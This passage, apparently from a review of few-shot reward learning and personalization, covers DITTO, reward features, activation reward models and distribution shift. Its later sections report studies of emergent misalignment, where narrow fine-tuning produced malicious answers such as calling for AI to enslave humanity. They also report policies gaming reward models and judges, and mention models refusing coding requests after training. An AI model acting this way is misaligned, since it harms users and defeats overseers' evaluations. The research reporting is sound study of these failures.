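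| Method | Emails and blogs (GPT-4 judging) | News articles (GPT-4 judging) | User study (users judging) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, no examples | 31.9% | 19.4% | 27.3% |
| GPT-4, user's own prompt | not tested | not tested | 46.9% |
| GPT-4, demonstrations in the prompt | 63.9% | 53.7% | 51.6% |
| Mistral 7B, demonstrations in the prompt | 46.9% | 40.4% | not tested |
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuning only | 56.8% | 73.9% | 55.5% |
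| Mistral 7B, DITTO | 71.7% | 82.5% | 68.8% |

DITTO's win rate averaged 77.1% over the 20 authors, against 65.3% for fine-tuning alone. Win rates depend on which models a method is compared with, and DITTO's average includes easy wins over models that had seen no examples. On the emails and blog posts, DITTO's lead over GPT-4 prompted with the demonstrations was not statistically significant.

The GPT-4 judge also makes mistakes. In a test, it correctly distinguished an author's real text from someone else's about 82% of the time. It judged only how closely a text resembled the author's writing, so a news article with an invented figure could win if it sounded like the author.

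The user study is better evidence, because the judges were the people whose preferences the model was supposed to learn. It was small, though, with 128 comparisons per method. DITTO won 88 of its comparisons, and fine-tuning won 71. Shaikh and colleagues report that DITTO's lead over every other method was statistically significant.

One participant replaced GPT-4's polite draft about a film with a message full of capitals and slang. DITTO's email about a recipe, a task with no demonstration, was also chatty, though much tamer than the participant's own writing. The team compared the words that GPT-4 and DITTO used and found that stock phrases such as "hope this message finds you well" were distinctive of GPT-4's emails. Some of DITTO's advantage may therefore have come from dropping GPT-4's default style, which these users disliked. Seven demonstrations, or even four, can easily reveal that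 dislike, but it is harder to infer from a few texts when a physician thinks an earache needs a doctor.

### What DITTO needs in order to work

Shaikh and colleagues also removed or changed parts of DITTO one at a time, using the emails and blog posts.

| Version | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Full DITTO | 70.1% |
| No comparisons between newer and older answers | 68.1% |
| No comparisons between demonstrations and older answers | 63.6% |
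| Model's answers sampled only once, at the start | 57.3% |
| π₀ replaced by the latest model in each round | 45.8% |

Fresh sampling matters a lot, presumably because answers from the start of training stop resembling the mistakes the model still makes. Keeping π₀ fixed matters even more. The team suspects that moving π₀ lets the model overfit, since the penalty no longer holds the model near its starting point. SPIN, an earlier method built for thousands of demonstrations, moves π₀, and it averaged only 57% in the main test.

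More computation helped up to a point. Increasing the number of rounds from one to four raised the win rate by 31.5% relative to its starting value, and increasing the sampled answers per demonstration from 2 to 10 raised it by 21%. Performance fell beyond six rounds, probably because of overfitting, and levelled off beyond 10 answers.

Adding demonstrations followed a similar pattern. Compared with a single demonstration, two raised the win rate by 5%, three or four by about 12%, and seven by only 15.4%. For a writer's style, an expert's fourth hour may therefore add much less than her first. But the curve shows the average similarity of the outputs and little about rare cases, so it could miss the value of an eighth demonstration that is the only one about a child.

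DITTO also relies on a model that already follows instructions. To check whether this earlier training was holding the other methods back, the team tried fine-tuning and prompting the raw pretrained version of Mistral. Both did much worse, winning only about 10% of comparisons against DITTO, which still started from the instruction-following version. The team concluded that a handful of demonstrations is not enough to teach both instruction-following and a personal style, though they did not run DITTO itself from the raw model in this test.

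Writing a demonstration takes longer than choosing between two outputs, so its usefulness depends partly on how many of those choices it replaces. One of DITTO's creators wrote four demonstrations and also labelled 500 pairs of outputs. When the pairs came from the unmodified Mistral, DPO on all 500 gave no improvement against DITTO. This is probably because neither output in a pair resembled what the person wanted, so choosing the better one gave little guidance. The labels did help when a model already fine-tuned on the demonstrations generated the pairs, but matching DITTO would still have taken more than 500 labelled pairs.

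The test covered one person's taste in emails, with 20 outputs per comparison, so the exact ratio of comparisons to demonstrations means little. Emails also favour demonstrations, because most people can write the email they want. Other tasks may not. A physician can often recognise a good answer about a rare disease more reliably than she could write one from memory, so a comparison may be the better label there.

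The method takes only about 15 minutes of computing time for seven demonstrations, compared with 2 minutes for fine-tuning. More seriously, the training made the models lose general abilities. When asked to write a program, they often refused, saying "I have no idea how to write code." The training had adjusted only a small set of added weights, so the team could fix this by switching those weights off for unrelated requests.

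DITTO's central assumption may fail in medicine. Med-PaLM's answers agreed with scientific consensus about as often as the clinicians' did, so a comparable model would often write sound answers in step 2, and DITTO would count all of them as losses. Advice that appears in both the demonstration and the model's answer should be largely unaffected, because the effects roughly cancel. But if the model's answer included a correct warning that the physician had left out, training could make that warning less likely. This hardly matters when the goal is to match an author's style, because anything the author doesn't do isn't part of that style.

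### Reward features

DITTO produces a policy for one person but no separate reward model. A developer who wants to score thousands of new answers by the physician's standards still needs a reward model, and a network with billions of weights can fit 100 comparisons in many different ways. Some developers keep correcting the reward model with the expert's written feedback during training, while others freeze most of its weights before she labels anything.

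Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, do this by splitting the reward into a part that everyone shares and a part that belongs to one person:

r(x, y) = w · φ(x, y)

Here φ(x, y) is a list of numbers, called reward features, that describe an answer, and w is a list of weights that describe how much a person cares about each feature. The dot means multiplying each feature by its weight and adding the results. Suppose there are three features, and the physician's weights are 4, 1 and 1 and a colleague's are 1, 2 and 1.

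| | Names warning signs | Brief | Reassuring | Physician's score | Colleague's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 4.1 | 1.7 |
| Answer B | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 3.1 | 2.7 |

The Bradley–Terry model then predicts that the physician prefers A 73% of the time and that her colleague prefers it 27% of the time. An ordinary reward model trained on both people's labels would have to predict something in between, which would match neither person's preferences. Real reward features don't have names like those in the table, because the network learns them from the data.

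To learn the features, developers need comparisons from many people, each labelled with an anonymous code for the person who made it. Training adjusts φ and every person's weights together. When the physician arrives, the developers freeze φ and fit only her weights using logistic regression, a standard statistical method that can work with few examples.

The table also shows why one comparison isn't enough. If all three weights start at zero, the model predicts a 50% chance that the physician prefers A. If she does prefer A, one training step changes each weight by the prediction error, 0.5, times the difference between A and B on that feature. The differences are 0.5, −0.5 and −0.5, so with a step size of 1 the weights become 0.25, −0.25 and −0.25. The model now predicts that she dislikes brevity and reassurance, though she mildly likes both, because the answer that left out warning signs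 happened to be briefer and more reassuring. If she then prefers the briefer of two answers that differ only in brevity, by 0.5, the same calculation raises the weight on brevity to just above zero.

Barreto and colleagues tested the method mostly on simulated users. They took GPT-4's ratings of answers for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following, and gave each simulated user a set of weights on these four ratings. The reward model saw only the resulting preferences. They then tested it on three simulated users who had contributed no training data. For two of them, it predicted roughly 70% of preferences, compared with 50% for guessing. A single shared reward model did as well, because these two users' tastes were close to the average. Adapting to the user made a real difference only for the third, whose tastes were the most unusual.

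The advantage over a single shared reward model was clearest when people disagreed. In one experiment, the team built the training raters in pairs with opposite tastes, and a reward model that ignored who had made each label did no better than chance. Reward features still predicted new users' preferences about as well as they had with raters who mostly agreed. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, given the same ten examples in their prompts, did worse than reward features on two of the three simulated users and about as well on the third. Both models are from 2024, so newer ones might narrow the gap.

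The team also used the scores to choose among 40 candidate answers. For this test, they replaced the four ratings with simple properties of the text, such as length and number of adjectives. After 30 comparisons from one simulated user, the adapted model's choice suited that user better than the shared model's choice 66% of the time, excluding ties.

These simulations favour the method because the users' preferences were constructed as weighted sums, which is what reward features assume. In a harder test, the raters were eight publicly available reward models. The team trained on seven and treated the eighth as the new user, repeating this so that each model was the new user once. Given enough examples, reward features matched or beat the shared model. The eight reward models were trained on real people's preferences, but each combines the preferences of many people, so the test still doesn't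 show how well ten comparisons capture one physician's preferences.

The method also depends on the crowd that came before her. Barreto and colleagues derive a bound on how far any one reward model's loss on its training data can be from its loss on the whole population. For a large number of raters m who make n comparisons each, it is close to

√(2 ln(2/δ) × (W/n + B) / m)

where δ is again the accepted risk of a misleading sample. W measures how much the loss varies within one person's comparisons, and B how much the average loss varies between people. More comparisons per person reduce only the W part, while more people reduce both. If W and B are equal, 500 comparisons from 500 people give a bound less than half as large as 500 comparisons from 50 people. A few experts are therefore poorly placed to supply the features themselves, though they can make good use of features learned from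 others.

If nobody in that crowd cared whether a dose suited a child's body weight, there may be no feature for it, and then no set of feature weights can let the reward model detect a wrong dose. A milder problem is that the feature exists but the labels don't determine its weight, as with brevity and reassurance after the first comparison. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), which uses the same weighted sum to teach robots, proposes detecting such features and asking about them next.

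### Activation reward models

A large language model may already be able to tell a good answer from a bad one. If so, the labels only have to indicate which standard to apply. In *Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment*, Chai, Mitra and colleagues (2026) use a few labelled examples to change how a model processes an answer. They alter its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while reading a text, without changing its weights. An earlier version with the same title (2025) describes the procedure.

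Developers turn each labelled example into a question, such as whether a response meets a criterion. As the model reads each question, the developers record the output of its attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. They then average each head's output over all the examples. The averages should preserve the standard of judgement that the examples share, while the details of individual answers mostly cancel out.

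Most of a model's heads have little to do with the criterion, so a search procedure tries different subsets on labelled examples and increasingly favours those that lead to correct verdicts. To score a new answer, the developers ask the model whether it meets the criterion, insert the stored averages at the chosen heads, and use the probability that the next word is "Yes" as the reward.

The team tested this on RewardBench, a standard collection of paired answers, where the reward model has to pick the better answer from each pair. The model was Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model that handles text and images.

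| Method | Accuracy on RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Asking the model directly, no examples | 72.0% |
| Eight examples in the prompt | 74.6% |
| Fine-tuning on 130 examples | 73.6% |
| Activation reward model, 12 examples | 76.1% |
| Activation reward model, 130 examples | 77.2% |
| GPT-4o, for reference | 87.6% |

Twelve examples gave most of the benefit, and the results for 20, 40 and 80 examples all fell between 76.0% and 76.9%. But the total improvement over asking the model directly was about five points, and the larger model was still ten points ahead. The physician might gain more by choosing a better model than by labelling another hundred examples.

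The team expects the method to work best where the criterion is narrow and clear, as in safety, because a few examples can define it, whereas a few maths problems can't cover geometry, number theory and the rest of the subject. The results only partly support this. On questions with images, accuracy on safety rose from 80% to 98%. On text alone it rose by 2 points, from 75.9% to 78.0%, and putting eight examples in the prompt did better, at 80.0%. Accuracy on reasoning, which should have been harder to improve, rose by 8 points.

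The gains were much larger on PreferenceHack, a test the team based on known weaknesses of reward models. In each part, a language model had rewritten the wrong answers to make them longer, more neatly formatted or more positive in tone. When asked directly, Qwen2.5-VL-7B picked the correct answer over a longer wrong one only 1.4% of the time, and GPT-4o did so 3.9% of the time. With 80 labelled examples, the activation reward model reached 78.4%. A second model, LLaVA-OneVision-7B, improved from 14.5% to 49.2%, which is still no better than guessing.

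It isn't clear what the model learned from the 80 examples. In the part on length, the wrong answers had all been made longer, in both the labelled examples and the test. The rules "prefer the correct answer" and "prefer the shorter answer" would therefore both fit most of the labels and do well on the test. The second rule would fail the physician whenever a patient needed a long answer. A test that mixed long correct answers with short wrong ones would show which rule the model had learned.

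Chai and colleagues also report that the method still works when some examples are noisy, which matters because one careless label among 12 could shift the average. The 2025 version's experiments measured how well the steered model judges, but did not train a policy on its scores. The method needs access to a model's internals, so it won't work with models that a company offers only through a website or paid service.

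### Learning from earlier tasks

A reward model can also be trained first on other tasks instead of on other people's labels. In *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (Hejna and Sadigh, 2022), these are robot tasks such as closing a window or opening a drawer. A person watches two short clips of the robot's behaviour and says which is better. The reward model scores each moment, adds up the scores over each clip, and puts the totals into the Bradley–Terry formula.

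Before anyone labels a new task, the reward model trains on comparisons from ten earlier ones. Hejna and Sadigh used model-agnostic meta-learning, a way of finding weights that are easy to adapt. Write ψ for the reward model's weights and Lᵢ for its loss on comparisons from earlier task i. The method looks for the ψ that makes this sum as small as possible:

Σᵢ Lᵢ(ψ − α∇Lᵢ(ψ))

The expression in the outer brackets gives the weights after one training step of size α on task i. The sum measures how well the reward model does on each task after that step. Mediocre starting weights can therefore beat decent ones if they improve enough in the step.

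While the robot practises a new task, the reward model is periodically updated with new comparisons. Each update restarts from the pretrained weights and uses all the comparisons collected so far, which worked better than continuing from the previous update.

PEBBLE, an earlier method that learns each task from scratch, needed up to 50,000 comparisons per task. Hejna and Sadigh used a twentieth as many and still reached nearly 100% success on almost all of six new simulated tasks. PEBBLE learned nothing useful from so few comparisons. But their method still used up to 2,500 per task, far more than a busy expert would supply, and a program that knew the true reward answered all the comparisons.

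People were harder to learn from because the method picks pairs on which several copies of the reward model disagree, and the two clips in such a pair often looked identical to a person. Hejna and Sadigh let users skip these pairs and mixed in more randomly chosen ones. With human answers, their method learned to close a window, which PEBBLE could not do at all. They also trained policies in simulation and moved them to a real robot arm, which had to reach two target points. With their method, the arm stopped about 6 centimetres from each point on average, compared with 10 and 13 for PEBBLE.

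All of this assumes that the new task shares some structure with the earlier ones, and on one task the earlier training hindered learning. A robot can close a door by slamming its arm into it, and PEBBLE made some progress on this task with human feedback. The pretrained reward model instead encouraged the robot to grasp the handle first, and Hejna and Sadigh think the pretraining was too constraining. They expect a reward model trained from scratch to do better than an adapted one when the new task is very different from the earlier ones.

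## Do the labels still hold on cases unlike those that were labelled?

The door-closing robot did badly because its earlier training had suited other tasks, and the physician's grades carry a similar risk if all 100 were for answers to adults with common complaints. Many rules fit the same grades, so it takes experiments to find out how far the grades carry over to other questions. Most of these experiments used thousands of labels on a narrow range of cases, which isn't the same as using few labels. (Training also causes a shift of its own by changing the policy's answers, but that is a separate problem.)

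### From easy cases to hard ones

Easy cases are cheaper to label, and experts make fewer mistakes on them. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, tested whether labels on easy cases can teach a model to handle hard ones. They used only 8 or 10 labelled examples in the prompt, or 160 for fine-tuning.

Their main model was Llama-2-70B, an open model from Meta. One test used science, mathematics and computing questions, with high-school questions as the easy ones and college questions as the hard ones. Another used GSM8K, where the easy problems took two or three steps and the hard ones six to eleven. The team measured how much of the benefit of hard examples the easy ones could provide:

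share recovered = (easy − none) / (hard − none)

Each term is the model's accuracy on hard questions after it is given easy examples, hard examples or no examples. If the three accuracies were 58%, 60% and 50%, easy examples would recover 8 of the 10 percentage points gained from hard examples, or 80%.

With examples in the prompt, the share recovered was between 70% and 100% for all six measures of difficulty. High-school examples prepared the model for college questions as well as college examples did. Fine-tuning on 160 examples gave shares in the same range on three of the four sets of questions, but not on GSM8K. The share recovered on college questions fell as the examples in the prompt got easier, from 74% with eighth-grade science questions (for pupils of about 13) to 57% with third-grade questions (for pupils of about 8).

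Earlier work was less encouraging. For example, BERT, a much smaller language model, did worse on commonsense questions after training on easy examples than after training on hard ones. Hase and colleagues think that newer models do better because they learned much more in pretraining, and that easy examples bring out this knowledge at every level of difficulty. Accuracy changed when the team used trivially simple questions in the right format, so the content of the examples mattered as well as their format.

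Labels on easy questions can even be a better choice than labels on hard ones. Physicists who have a PhD or are studying for one get up to 40% of some specialised questions in their field wrong, and labels on such questions will contain similar mistakes. In one test, Hase and colleagues assumed that hard labels were wrong twice as often as easy ones. Once the error rates reached 10% for easy labels and 20% for hard ones, training on the easy labels gave better results on hard questions.

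The team could not rule out that some test questions had appeared in the pretraining data, in which case the model may have remembered the answers. Also, a correct answer is the goal at every level of a physics course, whereas the physician's standard may change with the difficulty of the case. She might want a brief, reassuring answer about a cough. A hundred grades on such answers would not teach the model that a good answer about a rare disease might have to say that nobody can tell without medical tests.

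The ability to judge solutions may carry over to hard cases better than the ability to produce them, since checking a solution is often easier than finding one. In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on competition mathematics problems from levels 1 to 3 of a five-level scale, with each solution step labelled right or wrong. The reward models then scored solutions to problems at levels 4 and 5, for which they had received no labels. The proportions given in the paper imply about 5,000 easy training problems, so this was not a small set.

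The reward models helped choose among many solutions to the same problem, especially when the problem was hard. The team got a similar result in programming after training only on introductory exercises. A model with 34 billion parameters fully solved 3.3% of interview-level problems with one randomly sampled program, and 10.7% when a reward model picked the best of 16.

Reinforcement learning against the reward model helped much less on hard problems than on easy ones. In the main comparison, a smaller model's accuracy rose from 28.2% to 45.4% on easy problems but only from 12.2% to 14.9% on hard ones, a gain of about seven problems out of 262. A policy trained only on easy problems, with a reward for correct final answers, reached 14.1% on the hard ones. Letting the reward model score hard problems as well therefore added about two correct answers, which could easily be chance.

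### From one subject to another

In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) built 69 tests of how reward models perform under a distribution shift. In each test, they trained a reward model on one set of instructions and answers, then had it pick the better of two answers from a different set. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

Some results looked very good. LLaMA-30B, an early open model, picked the better answer to US history questions 84% of the time after training on Python programming. After training on easy picture puzzles, it scored 75% on much harder ones.

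Clymer and colleagues found a partial explanation that makes these scores less impressive. The reward models tended to favour answers that are predictable to a language model, and good answers are usually more predictable than bad ones. Programming labels may therefore have taught the model little about judging history. The team tested this with cases in which the predictable answer was wrong. One instruction asked for the name of an animal that barks, not in capitals, but mentioned that a reply in capitals would earn $100. Reward models often chose the wrong answer in these cases, such as the reply in capitals. The team thinks the models had learned to recognise how a person on the internet might behave, which usually but not always means following the instruction.

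On a benchmark of the 15 hardest distribution shifts, methods that worked on the reward model's internal representations did better than ordinary fine-tuning, but they still scored close to chance or below it on 6 of the 15. A score well below 50% means that the reward model has learned a consistent but wrong rule, which is worse than guessing.

A model can also score low because it lacks the ability to judge the new cases. Clymer and colleagues separate the two problems by dividing the reward model's accuracy on the new cases by the accuracy it can reach after training on those cases. They used at most 650 examples for the second training, so that it would bring out existing abilities rather than teach new ones. Suppose a reward model trained on the physician's grades for adults is 60% accurate on questions about children. If training on grades for children's questions would give 80%, the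 ratio is 75%, and labelling some of those questions should help. If that training would also give only 60%, the physician needs a better model.

LLaMA-30B is far behind current models, so the exact scores are mainly of historical interest. The method is still useful, because a test that shifts between distant subjects can look demanding even when a simple shortcut is enough to pass it.

### From one set of judges to another

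A new dataset often has different judges as well as different questions. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied this in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, using three datasets of comparisons about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. They trained each reward model on one dataset and tested it on the other two with the same broad aim.

Most of their reward models learned from weak labels. A small "teacher" model trained on half of a dataset's original labels and then labelled the other half. A larger "student" model trained only on the teacher's labels. This imitates a future in which people have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. Each student trained on between about 3,900 and 57,700 comparisons, so these sets were not small either.

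The table below gives the accuracy of Llama models trained on HelpSteer3, except in the last row, where the training labels came from the same dataset as the test. The student trained on 8,854 comparisons.

| Reward model | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher (1 billion parameters) | 74.0% | 53.0% | 63.9% |
| Student (8 billion), teacher's labels | 75.7% | 54.4% | 68.7% |
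| Student with ANCHOR, teacher's labels | 77.6% | 61.2% | 71.8% |
| Same large model, original HelpSteer3 labels | 79.3% | 61.0% | 73.5% |
| Same large model, original labels from the test's own dataset | 79.3% | 72.6% | 77.3% |

The ordinary student beat its teacher on HelpSteer3, but on Anthropic Helpful it was barely better than guessing. Across both model families and all six datasets, ordinary students did better than their teachers in 22 of 24 transfers, so they had learned something that carried over, though often not much. Le and colleagues describe results like the one on Anthropic Helpful as a failure to transfer, which is a little too strong.

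The fourth row of the table is more worrying for anyone collecting expert labels. The large model trained on original labels, the most accurate available in this study, scored only 61.0% on Anthropic Helpful, compared with 72.6% when trained on that dataset's own labels. Across the 24 transfers, ordinary students scored on average 6.37 points below a model trained on the target's own labels. With original labels from the source, the gap was still 5.22 points, so better labels on the same cases would have recovered little more than one point.

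The datasets differ in several ways, and Le and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the causes of the loss. The average preferred answer is 389 tokens long in HelpSteer3 and 56 in Anthropic Helpful. People supplied the preferences in those two datasets, while GPT-4 supplied the ratings behind UltraFeedback. Some of the loss may come from disagreement between judges rather than a failure to generalise. If two groups of judges want different things, a reward model that has learned the first group's preferences perfectly will still get some of the second group's wrong. The physician's grades don't have to predict the verdicts of a colleague who prefers shorter answers, unless the developers intend to serve both.

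Training on one dataset and testing on another can work better than using the same dataset for both. The large Llama model scored 89.3% on PKU-SafeRLHF, a harmlessness dataset, after training on 13,437 of that dataset's original labels. It scored 96.5% on the same test after training on only 3,931 labels from another dataset, RAIL. The Qwen models showed the same pattern. Perhaps RAIL's labels are cleaner, or its examples make the difference between safe and unsafe answers more obvious.

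Le and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning damages general knowledge in the pretrained model by pushing its internal representations towards features of one dataset. Their remedy, ANCHOR, keeps a frozen copy of the model from before training and adds a penalty to the loss:

loss = preference loss + λ × D

D is the average squared difference between the internal numbers that the trained model and the frozen copy compute at the last layer as they read the two answers. This penalty limits changes in how the reward model represents an answer, whereas the penalty in RLHF limits changes in the probability of the policy's answers. The team set λ to 0.0001. Larger values kept the model too close to its starting point to learn the preferences.

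In the table, ANCHOR raised accuracy on Anthropic Helpful by almost seven points, but the average improvement was much smaller. It reduced the 6.37-point gap to 5.45, which removed most of the part due to weak labels but only brought the student about level with a model trained on the original labels. In one of the cases where it failed, a Qwen student trained on HelpSteer3 with ANCHOR scored 56.8% on Anthropic Helpful, below both the ordinary student and the teacher. The method adds only about 14% to training time, so it may well be worth trying, but it doesn't replace labels on the new kind of case.

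### When wording affects the score

The design of a reward model also affects which shifts it can handle. An explicit reward model, the usual kind, is a language model with an added scoring head. The head computes the score r = u · h, where h is the list of internal numbers the model produces after reading a prompt and an answer, and u is a list of learned weights. Direct preference optimisation instead uses the policy as an implicit reward model, whose score depends on the factor by which training has changed an answer's probability.

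Developers can train explicit and implicit reward models from the same language model, with the same comparisons and the same Bradley–Terry loss. In earlier studies, the implicit models were usually worse at ranking new answers. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is because they rely more on the particular words in an answer.

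For example, suppose the answers are single words, the physician has preferred "Yes" to "No", and training adjusts only the last layer. In the explicit model, the update moves u towards the representation of "Yes" and away from that of "No". If the model represents "Certainly" similarly to "Yes", and "Never" similarly to "No", then "Certainly" now scores higher than "Never", even though neither word was in the labels.

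In the implicit model, the last layer has a separate row of weights for every word. The update changes only the rows for "Yes" and "No". The probabilities of "Certainly" and "Never" may still change, because all the probabilities must add up to 1, but they change by the same factor. Their scores therefore stay equal, and the model does no better than chance at predicting which the physician would prefer.

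In practice, training also changes the earlier layers, so implicit reward models are less limited than this. But Razin and colleagues show that raising the implicit score of one answer can leave the score of a paraphrase unchanged or lower it.

They also tested both kinds of reward model on six small language models, using training comparisons from UltraFeedback. When they reworded the test answers or translated them into another language, the explicit reward models were more often the more accurate kind. The implicit ones did about as well or better when the subject changed to mathematics or programming. A developer therefore has a good reason to use a separate scoring head if they expect patients to write in Portuguese, but less reason if they expect new subjects.

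An implicit reward model is also a policy, but it probably doesn't need to learn to write good answers before it can recognise them, so such a need is unlikely to explain the gap. Razin and colleagues tested this on a puzzle whose answer is a route that visits every point of a network once and returns to the start. Checking such a route is easy, while finding one can be very hard. The implicit reward model distinguished correct routes from incorrect ones 99.3% of the time, slightly more often than the explicit one, yet it couldn't produce a single correct route.

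UltraFeedback contains tens of thousands of comparisons. With only 100, the labelled answers would contain far fewer different words, so an implicit reward model might do even worse, although this experiment didn't test such small sets. DITTO's policy is also an implicit reward model, so the results suggest caution about using it to grade other people's emails, even though it may write good ones itself.

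### When a narrow lesson spreads

Labels can also change a model's behaviour in areas they were never meant to affect. *Emergent Misalignment*, a 2025 paper, reported that fine-tuning GPT-4o to write insecure code made it malicious in conversations unrelated to code. The training set had 6,000 examples, each pairing a request for programming help with an answer containing a security flaw. Betley, Warncke and colleagues published the work in *Nature* in 2026 as *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*.

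According to Nature Asia's *人工知能* (2026), a press summary in Japanese, the trained model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a selected set of unrelated questions, up from 0% before training. When asked for philosophical thoughts, it sometimes said that AI should enslave humanity.

The meaning of the examples mattered more than the code itself. The abstract of *Emergent Misalignment* reports that the effect disappeared when the user in each example asked for insecure code for a computer security class. Insecure code is a reasonable answer to that request, but it is a kind of betrayal when the user wanted working software. The model apparently learned something about the character of someone who would give such an answer.

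*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) found the same effect with bad advice. The OpenAI team generated 6,000 questions in each of eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance, and trained GPT-4o on wrong answers to them. Every set of wrong answers made the model broadly misaligned, while the matching sets of correct answers did not. After training on wrong advice about car maintenance, the model suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank. Subtly wrong answers, which a reviewer is less likely to notice, caused slightly more misalignment than absurd ones.

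To find the cause, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks down a model's internal activity into many separate features. They looked for features that became more active after the harmful training, then strengthened or weakened them one at a time. The feature with the most influence, which they call the "toxic persona", is normally active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better.

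Their explanation is that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many characters, some of them unpleasant. An unpleasant character is more likely to give bad advice about cars, so training on such advice makes the model imitate that character more strongly, including its other habits. The selection argument for small label sets applies here too, but with a bad outcome. The examples selected a way of answering that the model already knew, and it extended well beyond the subject of the examples.

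Later work supports parts of this account. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models. Strengthening a single feature made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. They also searched a million web documents for text associated with these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

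How far narrow training generalises depends on the model and the data. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) replicated emergent misalignment in GPT-4o, with the largest increase, 23.1 percentage points, on a test of deception. It also mentions an earlier study that found no misalignment in Qwen3-32B after training on insecure code. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) describe the misalignment as broad but uneven across questions. They could partly predict which questions would get misaligned answers from the model's internal activity before the narrow training. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), which used 6,000 examples of insecure code and 5,000 of bad medical advice, reports that different sets of bad advice have similar effects, which differ from those of insecure code.

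These training sets show that thousands of examples on one subject can change a model's behaviour on others, but not whether a hundred would. Wang and colleagues provide some evidence on smaller numbers of wrong answers by mixing them with correct ones in sets of 6,000. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the answers (1,500) were wrong for health advice, and 75% (4,500) for code. The toxic persona feature was already more active when only 5% (300) were wrong, although the model still passed the behavioural test.

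The physician is unlikely to give high grades to deliberately harmful advice, so a few careless grades among 100 probably won't make the model malicious. A consistent mistake is a bigger concern. Wang and colleagues also produced the effect with reinforcement learning, using a grader that rewarded wrong answers. A reward model that learned the physician's standards incorrectly could likewise reward many thousands of wrong answers, even though she labelled only 100.

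### Reversing the damage with few examples

Wang and colleagues then took the model they had trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code and tried to repair it by fine-tuning it on secure code. After 35 training steps, only 0.1% of its answers to the test questions were misaligned, a single ambiguous case. The set of secure code was small, though the paper gives its size as 120 examples in one place and 200 in another, and 35 steps of four examples each would make 140.

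Good health advice worked nearly as well, although it had nothing to do with code. After the same number of steps, 0.5% of answers were misaligned. But the model repaired with health advice was more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with secure code. The health advice had mostly stopped the bad behaviour from spreading, but had not fully removed the original habit of writing insecure code. On a wider range of tests, every kind of bad behaviour became less common, but some kinds had not returned to their original level after 180 steps.

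This is some of the best evidence that a small set of labels can have effects far beyond its subject, but it comes from a favourable case. GPT-4o had behaved well before the harmful training, so the new examples only had to restore a way of answering that the model had already learned well. Earlier training has not prepared a model in the same way for one physician's personal standard.

Good data can also make a problem harder to detect. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes models trained on mixtures of insecure code and examples of helpful, honest and harmless behaviour. In DeepSeek-V3.1, a large open model, ordinary tests found no sign of misalignment at any proportion of insecure code. But when the prompt began with coding instructions, the model gave misaligned answers, and did so more often as the share of insecure code rose. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 behaved similarly. The good examples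 had taught the models to behave well in ordinary conversation but not in settings that resembled the bad examples. A developer who repairs a model with a hundred good answers should therefore also test it on prompts like those in the bad examples.

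## What happens when a model is trained hard against a reward model built from few labels?

New subjects and new judges change the cases a reward model has to handle. Training changes them too, because it changes the answers the policy writes. Suppose the reward model built from the physician's 100 grades is right about nearly everything the policy writes today. Its one fault is that it gives top marks to answers that confidently list a dozen alarming causes, which she would mark down. If 1 answer in 100 is like that, an ordinary accuracy test will hardly detect the fault.

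In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n answers to each question and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. The chance that the patient gets an alarming list is 1 − 0.99^n, which is 10% for 10 answers, 63% for 100 and more than 99.9% for 1,000. Reinforcement learning leads to the same result. Each update makes high-scoring answers more likely, so one that was rare at the start becomes common, and the policy then produces variations of it that score even higher.

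At first this kind of training usually helps, since most high-scoring answers are better. As the policy runs out of real improvements to make, the remaining differences in score come increasingly from the reward model's errors. A reward model trained on few labels has more of these errors. A random sample of 100 answers has a 37% chance of containing no alarming list, in which case the physician's grades include no example of one for the reward model to learn from.

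A model can exploit a reward model with absurd outputs. *ScalePRM* (2025) describes a model trained on mathematics that appended an unrelated, already solved problem to its solutions. The reward model evaluated the appended problem and gave perfect scores, while accuracy on test problems fell to nearly zero.

Wrong answers that fool a judge can also look quite normal. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small models on grade-school maths, with larger language models judging the answers without seeing the correct ones. In one accepted answer, every step was right except the last, which added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41. A judge with 3 billion parameters accepted 57% of the smallest model's answers to held-out problems before training and 91% afterwards, while the share that were correct fell from 33% to 25%. Under a weaker judge, acceptance reached 100% and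 accuracy fell to 2%.

### The scaling laws of 2022

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) at OpenAI measured how far a policy can be optimised before this happens. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on its comparisons, then optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

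They measured the policy's distance from its starting point with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of ln [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] over the new policy's answers. This is the same quantity that the penalty in RLHF holds down. Writing d for its square root, they found that the gain in gold score followed

best-of-n: gain = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gain = d(α − β ln d)

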